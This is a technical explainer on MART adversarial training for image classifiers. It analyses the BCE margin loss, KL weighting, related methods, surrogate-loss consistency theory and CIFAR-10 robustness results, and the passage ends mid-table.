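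Hard images may improve robustness up to a point in training and harm it afterwards, which could explain part of the disagreement over the 2020 finding. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked training images by their average adversarial loss. The network fitted the easy images early and the hard ones late, and robust error on the test set rose during that late phase. Yet adding progressively harder images to the training set improved robustness if training stopped early.

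Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, argue most directly against the view that networks fail on hard cases because they haven't learned them well enough. They measured how much an attack changes the logits of test images. In a network with standard adversarial training, the logits changed less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. They infer that the network has learned the hard cases too well, meaning it reacts too little to the perturbation.

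I would be a mistake to lean on this much.

The inference is weak, because a small change in the logits can flip an image that the network barely classifies correctly, while an image classified by a wide margin can stay correct after a large change. Successful attacks would therefore show smaller logit changes even if the network had not over-learned anything. Wang and Liu also found the opposite pattern in a network trained on natural images, but they tested that network with random noise instead of an attack. Their measure of learning, the stability of the logits, is closer to what a KL term encourages than to what BCE encourages.

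### Images near the boundary

Wang, Ye and colleagues studied images that the network only just classifies correctly, a group missing from the 2020 comparison. They trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 and counted a correctly classified image as a boundary image if an attack bounded by 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual bound, could change its prediction. Reducing the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero changed natural accuracy but barely affected robustness. Weakening the perturbation on the other correctly classified images lowered robustness substantially.

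This doesn't contradict the claim that hard images matter most, because the two experiments concern different images. Boundary images are correctly classified by definition, while the sharp drop in the 2020 experiment came from misclassified ones. The experiments roughly agree where they overlap, since in both, a weaker attack on ordinary, correctly classified images made the network less robust.

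Together, these results suggest that difficulty alone does not determine how much an image's perturbation matters. This is tentative because the 2026 experiment did not compare groups of equal size. Such a small perturbation can probably change the model's prediction for only a minority of images, and changing a small group may have little effect whatever its role.

The 2026 experiment also does not test the finding about misclassified images. Its baseline already trains on them unperturbed, the treatment that sharply cut robustness in 2020. Wang, Ye and colleagues propose no change for these images in their own method, and list both the standard adversarial loss and MART's treatment among the workable options.

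## How does it fit into the full MART objective?

To build the MART loss, Wang and colleagues first wrote down an error count that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. They then replaced each part of the count with a smooth function, one of which is BCE.

### The error count

Let h(x) be the class that the network predicts for image x, and let 𝟙[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At any point in training, the network gets some natural training images right, h(x) = y, and the others wrong, h(x) ≠ y. For an image that it gets right, the risk is the ordinary one, whether the network errs on the adversarial example:

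$$R^{+}(x) = \mathbb{1}[h(x') \neq y]$$

For an image that it gets wrong, Wang and colleagues add a count of whether the attack changes the prediction:

$$R^{-}(x) = \mathbb{1}[h(x') \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq h(x')]$$

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* argues that the ordinary risk may be too hard to reduce for an image that the network misclassifies even without an attack, so the extra count gives training the easier target of keeping its prediction stable. Correctly classified images don't need the extra count because h(x) = y makes the two indicators identical, so adding it would only double the risk.

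An indicator for misclassification joins the two cases into one formula:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[h(x_i') \neq y_i] + \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h(x_i')]\cdot\mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]\Big)$$

For a photograph of a cat, the possible values are:

| Natural prediction | Adversarial prediction | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 0 |
| Cat | Dog | 1 |
| Dog | Dog | 1 |
| Dog | Frog | 2 |

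The table has no row in which the prediction goes from "dog" to "cat", because the attacker looks for a misclassified image and the unperturbed image is already misclassified. The extra count therefore penalises only a switch from one wrong class to another. With two classes, no such switch is possible, so the formula reduces to the ordinary adversarial error.

MART's KL term can penalise a change from one wrong class to another, which is odd because a cat misclassified as a frog is no worse for accuracy than one misclassified as a dog. The reason for giving misclassified images extra weight is mainly empirical, as a KL term on those images had clearly improved robustness in the 2020 experiment.

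### Three surrogates

Wang and colleagues replace the three indicators as follows:

| Indicator | Surrogate |
|---|---|
| The network errs on the adversarial example, $\mathbb{1}[h(x') \neq y]$ | $\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y)$ |
| The attack changes the prediction, $\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq h(x')]$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))$ |
| The network errs on the natural example, $\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y]$ | $1 - p_y(x)$ |

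The MART loss for one image is then

$$\ell = \mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x'))\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the weighted KL term and does not appear in the error count. Wang and colleagues used λ = 6 when testing the parts of MART and λ = 5 in their main comparisons.

The factor 1 − p_y(x) is a soft version of the split into right and wrong. A hard split, like any error count, has no useful gradient. The soft weight depends more on the network's confidence in the true class than on whether its prediction is correct. A misclassified image always has a weight of at least 0.5, since some other class has at least as much probability as the true one. However, a correctly classified image can have a larger weight than a misclassified one. Suppose the true class is "cat". If the network gives "cat" 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over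 nine other classes, it classifies the image correctly, and the weight is 0.7. The weight is only 0.55 if the network gives "cat" 0.45 and misclassifies the image as "dog" with probability 0.5.

MART therefore uses probabilities from two different images. The margin term in BCE uses the probability of the strongest wrong class on the adversarial example, while the weight uses the probability of the true class on the natural example. The two are easy to mix up, and Wang and colleagues once describe the weight in terms of the adversarial example, although their definition of the loss uses the natural one.

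The strongest wrong class, which BCE's margin term pushes down, is often the same on the natural image as on the adversarial one. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that when a CIFAR-10 network misclassified an adversarial example, it predicted the strongest wrong class from the natural image 77% of the time. In the other 23% of cases, a margin term computed on the natural image would have pushed down a different class from the one the attack reached.

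### A worked example

Suppose the network gives a natural cat photograph the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for cat, dog, frog and truck, and the adversarial version (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05). With λ = 6, the loss is:

| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| BCE | −ln 0.4 − ln(1 − 0.5) | 1.609 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) | 0.097 |
| Weighted KL term | 6 × 0.097 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.291 |
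| MART loss | 1.609 + 0.291 | 1.900 |

If CE replaced BCE, the total would be 0.916 + 0.291 = 1.207. BCE makes up about 85% of the MART loss here, and the margin term alone is more than twice the weighted KL term.

The error count for this image is 1. The extra count is zero because the network classifies the natural photograph correctly, whereas the smooth loss keeps half of the extra term. The KL divergence is also small for an attack that flips the prediction from "cat" to "dog". It is only 0.097, or 0.58 after multiplying by λ, while the indicator it replaces is 1. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2022) acknowledge that their own, similar loss has this gap, because the KL divergence is not an upper bound on the count. A low value therefore doesn't guarantee that the prediction is stable.

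The gradients on the logits show how the parts interact. As before, training lowers a logit whose gradient is positive.

| Part of the loss | Acts on the logits of | Cat | Dog | Frog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCE | Adversarial example | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted KL term | Adversarial example | −0.30 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Weighted KL term | Natural example | 0.04 | −0.46 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

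The weighted KL term pulls the natural and adversarial predictions towards each other. On the adversarial example, this reinforces BCE by raising "cat" and lowering "dog". The natural prediction is the better of the two, so the term makes it worse by raising "dog" and very slightly lowering "cat". However, the same network weights produce both predictions, so BCE's larger push towards "cat" will usually carry over to the natural image.

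MART has no separate term for classifying the natural image correctly. The true label directly affects the prediction on that image only through the weight, since raising p_y(x) shrinks the weighted KL term. In this example, that effect reduces the gradient on the natural "cat" logit from 0.19 to 0.04, whereas the CE term on natural examples in TRADES would contribute −0.50. This may be one reason MART networks tend to be less accurate than TRADES networks on natural images.

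### Which images should get the most weight?

Yang and colleagues argue that the weight should depend on the adversarial example. Their method, ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization), multiplies the KL divergence by 1 − p_y(x′). If an image has a true-class probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.2 after it, the weight is 0.1 in MART and 0.8 in ARoW. MART therefore relies almost entirely on BCE for such an image.

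Yang and colleagues derive ARoW's weight from an upper bound on robust error. They prove that robust error is at most the natural error plus the share of images for which the attack changes the prediction and the true class has a probability below one half on the adversarial example. They then replace the indicator for the probability condition with 2(1 − p_y(x′)), which is never smaller. They say that no comparable theoretical explanation exists for MART.

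That criticism is mostly fair. MART's error count is also an upper bound on the adversarial error, but only because it adds a non-negative quantity to that error, as any penalty would. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound that suggests weighting by p_y(x), the reverse of MART's weight, and the resulting method, ARoW, did better than MART in their tests. They conclude that MART's weight may be suboptimal. But ARoW also replaces BCE with a form of CE on natural images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight. Isolating it would require keeping BCE and changing only the weight.

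### The training algorithm

MART repeats the following steps for each batch of training images:

1. Add random noise to each natural image, drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range.
2. Run PGD on plain CE to turn each noisy image into an adversarial example. Wang and colleagues take ten steps, each a quarter of the bound, which is 2/255 on CIFAR-10.
3. Hold the adversarial examples fixed and compute the network's predictions for them and for the natural images.
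4. Compute the MART loss and take one gradient step on the network's weights.

MART holds the adversarial examples fixed, so the gradient does not flow back through the PGD steps, as Gowal and colleagues note for standard adversarial training. The margin term adds almost no computation. The weighted KL term needs an extra pass through the network for the natural images, so each batch takes about twelve forward and backward passes instead of the eleven in standard adversarial training.

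Wang and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.1 when they tested the parts of MART on a ResNet-18, but 0.01 in their main CIFAR-10 comparison. The main comparison also used more than seventeen times stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Why the attack still uses cross-entropy

Wang and colleagues used CE for the inner step because it is the usual choice, and said other attack losses could also work. They tried KL divergence there and saw no benefit. They do not report trying BCE.

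CE is a better attack objective than it looks. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the gradient by a positive number has no effect on the result. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, prove that the gradient of CE is 1 − p_y times the gradient of a smoothed gap between logits:

$$\log\sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j} - z_y$$

An attack on CE therefore takes the same steps as an attack on this smoothed gap. The smoothed gap is at least as large as the true gap, which Robey and colleagues' attacker maximises, and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1), which is about 2.2 for ten classes.

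The smoothed gap differs most from the true gap when the wrong classes have similar probabilities. In the earlier ten-class example, they did, and an attacker maximising CE chose perturbation A, which causes no error, over perturbation B, which does. For A, the smoothed gap is 2.09 and the true gap is −0.10.

BCE would not fix this. It is 2.31 for A and 1.43 for B, so an attacker maximising BCE would also choose A. Keeping CE in the inner step therefore seems reasonable, at least compared with using BCE. It also helps research, because networks trained with CE and BCE in the outer step face the same kind of attack during training, so comparing them tests only the outer loss.

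### Logit pairing and MMA

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tied natural and adversarial predictions together before MART did. It adds the squared distance between the natural and adversarial images' logits to the training loss. It uses CE on both images, although Wang and colleagues' summary of the method lists CE only for the adversarial image.

Adding 1 to every logit of one image changes the distance between logits but not a divergence between probabilities, because the image's probabilities stay the same. Logit pairing also gives improbable classes as much influence as probable ones. In the worked example, if the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, "frog" and "truck" account for about three quarters of the squared distance, even though the attack lowered their combined probability by only 0.1.

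*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that logit pairing has most of its effect on the natural image. CE already raises the adversarial example's true logit and lowers the wrong ones, and the CE term is typically about ten times larger than the pairing term. Pairing also lowers the natural image's true logit and raises the wrong ones, which makes the network less confident. MART's KL term has a partly similar effect, as the gradients on the natural "cat" and "dog" logits showed.

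One of Kannan and colleagues' results supports this reading. They tried clean logit pairing, which pairs random natural images, usually from different classes, and still measured high robustness on two datasets of digits. Wang and colleagues' summary incorrectly describes this variant as pairing natural images with their adversarial versions. Making the logits of unrelated images similar can hardly help a network tell them apart, so the benefit probably came from smaller logits. Gowal and colleagues list logit pairing among the defences that stronger attacks later broke.

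MMA (Max-Margin Adversarial) training is closer to MART in that it also treats misclassified images differently. For each correctly classified image, Ding and colleagues search for the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary and apply CE at that point, unless the image is already far enough from the boundary. For each misclassified image, they apply CE to the natural version. They found that this loss alone made the network's loss surface too flat for PGD to search well, so they added CE on all natural images. Wang and colleagues leave this added term out of their summary.

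| Method | Loss based on the true label | Term linking the two predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | CE on natural and adversarial examples | λ × squared distance between logits |
| MMA | CE at the boundary for correctly classified images, plus CE on natural examples | None |
| MART | BCE on adversarial examples | λ × KL × (1 − p_y(x)) |
| ARoW | Label-smoothed CE on natural examples | 2λ × KL × (1 − p_y(x′)) |

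The hard split in MMA makes training change abruptly near the boundary. If the true-class probability in a two-class problem falls from 0.51 to 0.49, MMA stops perturbing the image, while MART's weight rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. Leaving misclassified images unperturbed, as MMA does, sharply reduced robustness in the 2020 experiment.

Ding and colleagues considered using the true logit gap in the outer step but chose CE, partly because the gap's gradients were unstable, jumping when the strongest wrong class changes. BCE's margin term has the same kind of jump, but the CE part softens it.

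### Adding unlabelled images

Wang and colleagues also describe a version of MART for unlabelled images. An ordinary classifier, trained without attacks on the labelled images, assigns a predicted label to each unlabelled one. Training then uses the same MART loss on both groups:

$$L = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(x, y) + \gamma \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(x, \hat{y})$$

Here ŷ is the predicted label, or pseudo-label, and γ sets the weight of the unlabelled images. The procedure follows two earlier methods, UAT++ and RST. At this stage, RST uses the TRADES loss, and UAT++ uses CE on the adversarial example plus an unweighted KL term. Wang and colleagues tested their version on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 and 500,000 extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, and released the network trained with 500,000.

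Incorrect pseudo-labels are a particular problem for BCE. Suppose the ordinary classifier labels a photograph of a dog as "cat", but the network being trained recognises the dog. "Dog" is then the strongest wrong class, so BCE pushes down the correct answer twice as hard as CE would. The KL divergence itself doesn't cause this problem because it doesn't use the label.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters. Gowal and colleagues found MART slightly more robust than standard adversarial training when both used only CIFAR-10, but no better when both also used 500,000 pseudo-labelled images. Wrong labels could explain that, but the extra data may also have left less room for a change of loss to improve robustness.

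### Implementing the loss

The code for *Friendly Adversarial Training*, a method that stops the attack early, includes a MART loss based on Wang and colleagues' repository. To find the strongest wrong class, it sorts the adversarial probabilities and takes the top class, or the second class if the top one is the true class.

The margin term needs protection against the logarithm of zero, because rounding can make p_m exactly 1. The code therefore computes

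$$-\log(1.0001 - p_m + 10^{-12})$$

The extra 0.0001 caps the margin term at about 9.2. The 10⁻¹² has no practical effect here, since the rest of the expression is at least 0.0001, but it matters in the KL divergence, where the code adds it to the adversarial probabilities before taking their logarithm. The code computes the weight as 1.0000001 − p_y(x), which keeps it from reaching zero. It also lets the gradient flow through the weight, so training can reduce the weighted KL term by increasing the model's confidence on the natural image.

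The cap changes the gradient as well as the loss. The margin term's gradient on the strongest wrong logit is no longer p_m but

$$\frac{p_m(1 - p_m)}{1.0001 - p_m}$$

This is almost the same for most predictions, but falls to about one half at p_m = 0.9999 and to zero at p_m = 1. So on the most extreme errors, the margin term stops contributing and BCE behaves like CE. Such predictions are probably rare in adversarial training, because it tends to produce less confident networks.

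Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids the constant altogether:

$$\mathrm{BCE} = 2\log\sum_{k} e^{z_k} - \log\sum_{k \neq m} e^{z_k} - z_y$$

Standard software libraries have a numerically stable function for the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so this version keeps the exact gradient even when the network assigns a wrong class a probability close to 1.

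## Is it a sound substitute for the classification error?

Wang and colleagues replaced the error count with BCE because it worked well in their experiments, and did not argue that minimising BCE also minimises errors. On natural data, minimising BCE does minimise errors when there are two classes. With three or more, it can fail, but only on inputs where no class has a probability above one half. Under attack, even minimising CE is not guaranteed to minimise errors in general.

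### What a surrogate should guarantee

Suppose an input is ambiguous, so that a fraction π_k of the images identical to it belongs to class k. The best prediction is the class with the largest π_k. A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its average towards its lowest possible value always drives the error rate towards its lowest possible value too. Properness is a stronger requirement, under which the expected loss must be lowest only when the predicted probabilities p equal the true probabilities π.

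CE meets both requirements on natural data. Its expected value for one input is

$$-\sum_k \pi_k \log p_k = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,p)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the KL divergence is zero only when p = π. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) show in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* that if the network is flexible enough to represent the best classifier, the error rate exceeds its minimum by at most √(2 × the excess CE). An average CE within 0.005 of its minimum therefore guarantees an error rate within ten percentage points of the best.

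BCE does have one advantage over CE, a tighter upper bound on the error count. When the classifier errs, p_y is at most p_m, so BCE is at least −log(p_m(1 − p_m)), which is never below ln 4 (about 1.39). BCE divided by ln 4 is therefore never smaller than the error count. Because BCE is at most 2·CE, this bound is never looser than CE divided by ln 2.

The CE bound is 1.32 for both of the earlier predictions, the wrong one (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05) and the right one (0.4, 0.22, 0.2, 0.18). The BCE bound is 1.16 for the wrong prediction and 0.84 for the right one. If training can drive the average BCE to zero, the errors must vanish too. Problems arise when ambiguous inputs keep the loss above zero.

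### The best prediction for an ambiguous input

Take an image with true probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for frog, and let the network output any probabilities at all. Assume for now that cat comes out on top and dog is at least as probable as frog. When the label is "cat", the strongest wrong class is dog. When the label is "dog" or "frog", it is cat. The expected BCE is then

$$-0.5\log p_c - 0.3\log p_d - 0.2\log p_f - 0.5\log(1-p_d) - 0.5\log(1-p_c)$$

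The first three terms are the expected CE, and on their own they would give back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The fourth term penalises only the larger of the two runners-up, which favours making them equal. Setting both to q, so that cat has 1 − 2q, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{1-2q} + \frac{1}{2(1-q)} = \frac{1}{q} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 4q^2 - 4.5q + 1 = 0$$

The relevant root is q = (9 − √17)/16, or about 0.305, which leaves 0.390 for cat.

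Breaking the tie between dog and frog raises the expected loss. Moving a little probability from frog to dog raises it at a rate of −0.1/q + 0.5/(1 − q), about 0.39, and moving it the other way raises it faster. Expected BCE is a convex function of the probabilities, so a point that no small change can improve is the overall minimum. The loss there is 1.494, compared with 1.555 for the true probabilities. Minimizing BCE therefore gets the top class right, but it understates that class's probability and assigns dog and frog equal probabilities.

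If the true probabilities are 0.4 for cat and 0.3 for each of the other two classes, the prediction that minimizes expected BCE is one third for each class. Raising the predicted probability of cat from there by a small amount t, and lowering the other two by t/2 each, reduces the expected cross-entropy term by 0.3t but increases the expected margin term by 0.6t. The expected loss is 1.504 for the uniform prediction and 1.538 for the true probabilities.

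This makes BCE inconsistent. A prediction of (0.333, 0.334, 0.333) has almost the lowest possible expected BCE, yet its top class is dog, which is wrong 70% of the time, while cat would be wrong only 60% of the time.

| True probabilities | Prediction with the lowest expected BCE | Top class |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.868, 0.066, 0.066) | Kept |
| (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.429, 0.400, 0.171) | Kept |
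| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.390, 0.305, 0.305) | Kept |
| (0.46, 0.44, 0.1) | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | Tied |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | Tied |

The damage is limited. The prediction that minimizes the expected loss never gives a less likely class a higher probability than a more likely one, because swapping the two probabilities would lower the loss. A class with a true probability π above one half always gets the highest predicted probability, with no ties. If it were tied with one other class, shifting a little probability to it from that class would lower the CE part and change the margin part in proportion to 1 − 2π, which is negative. A slightly longer calculation covers ties among more classes. When all the classes except the most likely one are equally likely, the minimizing prediction is uniform if the most likely class has a true probability of at most 2(K − 1)/K², which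 is 0.44 for three classes but only 0.18 for ten.

All this follows from the formula, not from experiments on trained networks. CIFAR-10 gives each image a single label, and most of its images are clear, so a network that could output any probabilities would put all the probability on that label under either loss. Real networks are more constrained, and one that can't tell certain cats from certain dogs under attack faces much the same trade-off as with an ambiguous image. The levelling could then matter in practice, but only measurements, for example of logit margins, can show how much.

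BCE's lack of properness also affects MART's other component, because its weight, 1 − p_y(x), depends on the predicted probability. Yang and colleagues use label-smoothed CE in their method, ARoW, because they want accurate probabilities for a similar weight. If a network trained on BCE predicted "cat" with probability 0.39 for a natural cat photograph, and the true probability was 0.5, MART's weight would be 0.61 instead of 0.5.

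Other multi-class losses have a similar problem. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies losses that depend only on the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong score. With more than two classes, no convex, non-increasing function of that gap has a useful guarantee, because even at the surrogate's minimum, the best general bound on the excess error is no lower than one half. The theorem does not cover BCE, which depends on more than the gap, but the two cases are much alike. As with BCE, many of these losses regain a guarantee when some available classifier labels every input correctly.

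### BCE is not convex in the logits

CE is a convex function of the logits, meaning its value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. With three or more classes, BCE is not convex where the strongest wrong class has a probability above one half.

To see this, change the logits in a direction v that leaves z_m alone and satisfies Σ p_k v_k = 0 over the remaining classes. The second derivative of BCE in that direction is

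$$\frac{1-2p_m}{1-p_m}\sum_{k\neq m} p_k v_k^2$$

Once p_m, the probability of the most likely wrong class m, exceeds one half, BCE curves downwards in some logit directions. These directions shift probability among the other classes while leaving p_m unchanged to first order. With two classes, no such direction exists because only one class remains besides m, and BCE equals 2·CE.

A numerical example shows that BCE is not convex in the logits. Suppose the label is "cat" and the logits for cat, dog and frog are 0, ln 8 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. BCE is then 3.91. Raising the cat logit by 1 and lowering the frog logit by 1 gives 2.68, and the opposite change gives 4.68. These two values average 3.68, and a convex function could not exceed that average at the midpoint, where BCE is 3.91.

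The lack of convexity probably matters little for optimisation in practice, since even CE is not convex in the weights of a deep network. It matters more for theory, because many known results on adversarial surrogates apply only to convex losses.

### Consistency under attack

Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-case classification error within the permitted bound. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent if minimising its worst-case value also minimises that error. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution in binary classification. BCE is convex when there are two classes, so the theorem applies to both BCE and CE.

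The proof is short. A binary classifier can output a single score α, whose sign gives the class, and the loss is φ(α) for one label and φ(−α) for the other. Meunier and colleagues show that adversarial consistency is impossible if a score of zero minimises the expected loss when both labels are equally likely. For a convex loss it always does:

$$\tfrac12\varphi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\varphi(-\alpha) \;\ge\; \varphi(0)$$

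A score near zero is harmless without an attacker, since either answer is equally good on such an input, but it is dangerous under attack because the sign can flip between neighbouring points with almost no change in the loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) describes a case in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. Suppose the score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. As n grows, the worst-case loss approaches its minimum. But the attacker can move any point to the centre, so every example of either class becomes an error, whereas a classifier that always gave the same answer would be wrong only half the time.

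Two earlier papers reached similar conclusions using a more disputed definition of error. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proved a negative result for convex losses with linear models, and *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) went beyond linear models. Meunier and colleagues object that both papers count a score of exactly zero as an error for either label. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker, which obscures what the attack contributes to the failure.

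The failure may be rare in real data; Frank calls the counterexample "fairly atypical". For data with a probability density, standard convex losses such as CE are adversarially consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect its robust error. It is unique in this sense if some optimal attack leaves no region of positive probability where both classes are equally likely. Meunier and colleagues also show that the usual consistent losses remain consistent under attack if some classifier achieves zero robust error. Both results apply to two-class BCE.

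With three or more classes, BCE is not convex, but it is still not a sound substitute for the classification error. A network can give the same prediction throughout an input's neighbourhood, so that an attacker cannot change it, and the earlier (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) calculation then still applies. MART also evaluates BCE at the point where PGD found a high CE. The same point maximises both losses when there are two classes, but with more classes it may not maximise BCE, so results about worst-case BCE don't quite describe MART's training loss.

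None of this makes BCE worse than its main rivals. In *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) note that adversarial CE has no general consistency guarantee when the classifier comes from a restricted set, such as networks of a given design, and they prove that the same is true of TRADES.

Multi-class guarantees exist for some non-convex losses, including the ρ-margin loss, which Zhong analyses. This loss equals 1 when the true class's score does not exceed the highest wrong score, falls linearly as the gap grows, and is zero once the gap reaches ρ. It is flat for misclassified examples, so its gradient gives no direction for correcting them. Awasthi and colleagues therefore derive smoother losses that are easier to train with, and Mao and colleagues do the same for a family that includes CE.

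### Lower loss, more errors

Consistency concerns what happens as the loss approaches its minimum. Practitioners often compare two imperfect networks, and the one with the lower loss may not make fewer errors. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that a loss always ranks classifiers in the same order as their robust error only if the loss is a rescaled error count, plus at most a constant for each label. No loss that is useful for gradient training has this form.

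They also prove that, for CE and several margin losses, there is a dataset on which a classifier with nearly 100% robust error has a lower worst-case loss than one with no robust error. They don't discuss BCE, but it meets the condition of their theorem. Its lowest value is zero on correct predictions and ln 4 on wrong ones, and its value on correct predictions can be as high as ln(K²/(K − 1)), which is at least ln 4.

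In the earlier ten-class example with perturbations A and B, a network whose predictions always looked like B would always be wrong, yet its BCE of 1.43 would be lower than the 2.31 of a network whose predictions always looked like A and were always right.

Such examples show what can happen, but not how often it does. Le and colleagues did find pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower CE under their attack had the higher error count. Comparisons of BCE with CE should therefore use robust accuracy rather than loss values.

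### The risk bound behind ARoW

Yang and colleagues contrast MART's lack of a theoretical derivation with the upper bound behind ARoW. In the notation used for MART's error count, with x′ now chosen to change the prediction if any permitted perturbation can, their bound for one image is

$$\mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq y] + \mathbb{1}[h(x) \neq h(x')]\cdot\mathbb{1}[p_y(x') < \tfrac12]$$

If the network misclassifies the natural image, the first term counts the error. If it classifies the natural image correctly but an attack succeeds, the prediction changes to a wrong class with a higher probability than the true one. The true class then has a probability below one half, ignoring exact ties, so the second term counts the error. With two classes, the bound equals the robust error, because a misclassified image whose prediction changes must become correct, which makes the last indicator zero.

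Set beside MART's error count, however, this bound looks less distinctive than that contrast suggests. For a photograph of a cat and the same adversarial example in both formulas, the values are:

| Natural prediction | Adversarial prediction | MART's count | ARoW's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Cat | Dog | 1 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| Dog | Dog | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Dog | Frog | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |

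The totals agree in every row. They can differ only if the perturbation turns a wrong prediction into a correct one with a probability below one half, which MART's attack is not designed to do. Both formulas overcount the same event, a switch from one wrong class to another.

The methods differ in how they divide the total error and which smooth functions they substitute. When an attack turns "cat" into "dog", MART counts the error in the term that becomes BCE, while ARoW counts it in the term that becomes a weighted KL divergence. Yang and colleagues' derivation therefore gives a reason for ARoW's weight, but it does not show that BCE is a worse substitute for the adversarial error. It also does not guarantee that ARoW's final loss is consistent, because a classifier that minimizes an upper bound on the error may not minimize the error itself.

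## How much robustness does it add, and does the gain survive strong attacks?

One experiment in the MART paper replaces BCE with CE and changes nothing else. BCE did clearly better, but the attack was PGD-20, and the paper reports the result only as a plotted curve, without numbers. Almost all the other evidence concerns MART as a whole. MART's large early lead shrank or disappeared when other groups retrained it and used stronger attacks, though part of the decline was not caused by the stronger attacks.

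### The test that isolates BCE

Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 6 and plotted its robust accuracy under PGD-20 during training. Replacing BCE with CE, with the weighted KL term unchanged, lowered robust accuracy throughout the run, so the gap is unlikely to come from one lucky epoch. It could still come partly from step size, because BCE's gradients on the logits are up to twice as large as CE's. A third run with CE multiplied by a constant would have helped to settle that.

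They also moved BCE from the adversarial example to the natural one. Robustness dropped, and the network overfitted badly late in training. After the move, the network learns from adversarial examples only through the weighted KL term, which is small for images that it classifies confidently. The result therefore mostly shows that MART needs some loss on adversarial examples that uses the true label. CE also uses the true label, so the result is limited evidence for BCE in particular.

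Another set of curves shows training with parts of the MART loss removed. BCE alone gave much less robustness than full MART. The KL term helped mainly after epoch 80, by limiting overfitting, while weighting that term helped throughout training. The plots don't include a run with CE alone, which would be standard adversarial training at the same settings, so they can't show whether BCE helps by itself or only alongside the KL term.

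Wang and colleagues then varied λ from 0.5 to 50 and found MART more robust than TRADES across the range. The comparison favours MART when λ is small, because MART still trains on adversarial examples through BCE, while the TRADES loss is little more than CE on natural images.

Comparing two papers gives a rough estimate of BCE's effect. Wang and colleagues trained MART with BCE on WideResNet-34-10 and measured 58.6% accuracy under PGD-20 at the best epoch and 57.4% at the last. Altinisik and colleagues trained MART with CE on the same architecture and reported 56.3% and 52.2%. Taken at face value, BCE added 2.3 percentage points at the best epoch and 5.2 at the last.

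The drop between the best and last epochs is also smaller with BCE, 1.2 points compared with 4.1. If extra emphasis on hard images caused overfitting, one would expect a larger drop. But the two groups may have trained with different settings, which can easily change robust accuracy by several points, so I would treat the 2.3 figure as a guess at the order of magnitude.

### MART's original lead

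In the main CIFAR-10 comparison of the 2020 paper, MART had 55.57% accuracy under PGD-20, against 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for standard adversarial training. Natural accuracy was similar, between 82.9% and 84.4%. On MNIST, MART's lead over standard training was smaller, 96.5% against 94.6%. The comparison used a weight of 4 on the KL term in TRADES, below the usual 6, which probably made TRADES slightly less robust.

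Wang and colleagues also trained the larger WideResNet-34-10. They attacked it with PGD-20 and with a version of PGD that maximises the gap between the highest wrong-class logit and the true-class logit.

| Method | Natural | PGD-20, best epoch | PGD-20, last epoch | Logit gap, best epoch | Logit gap, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 52.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% | 48.5% |
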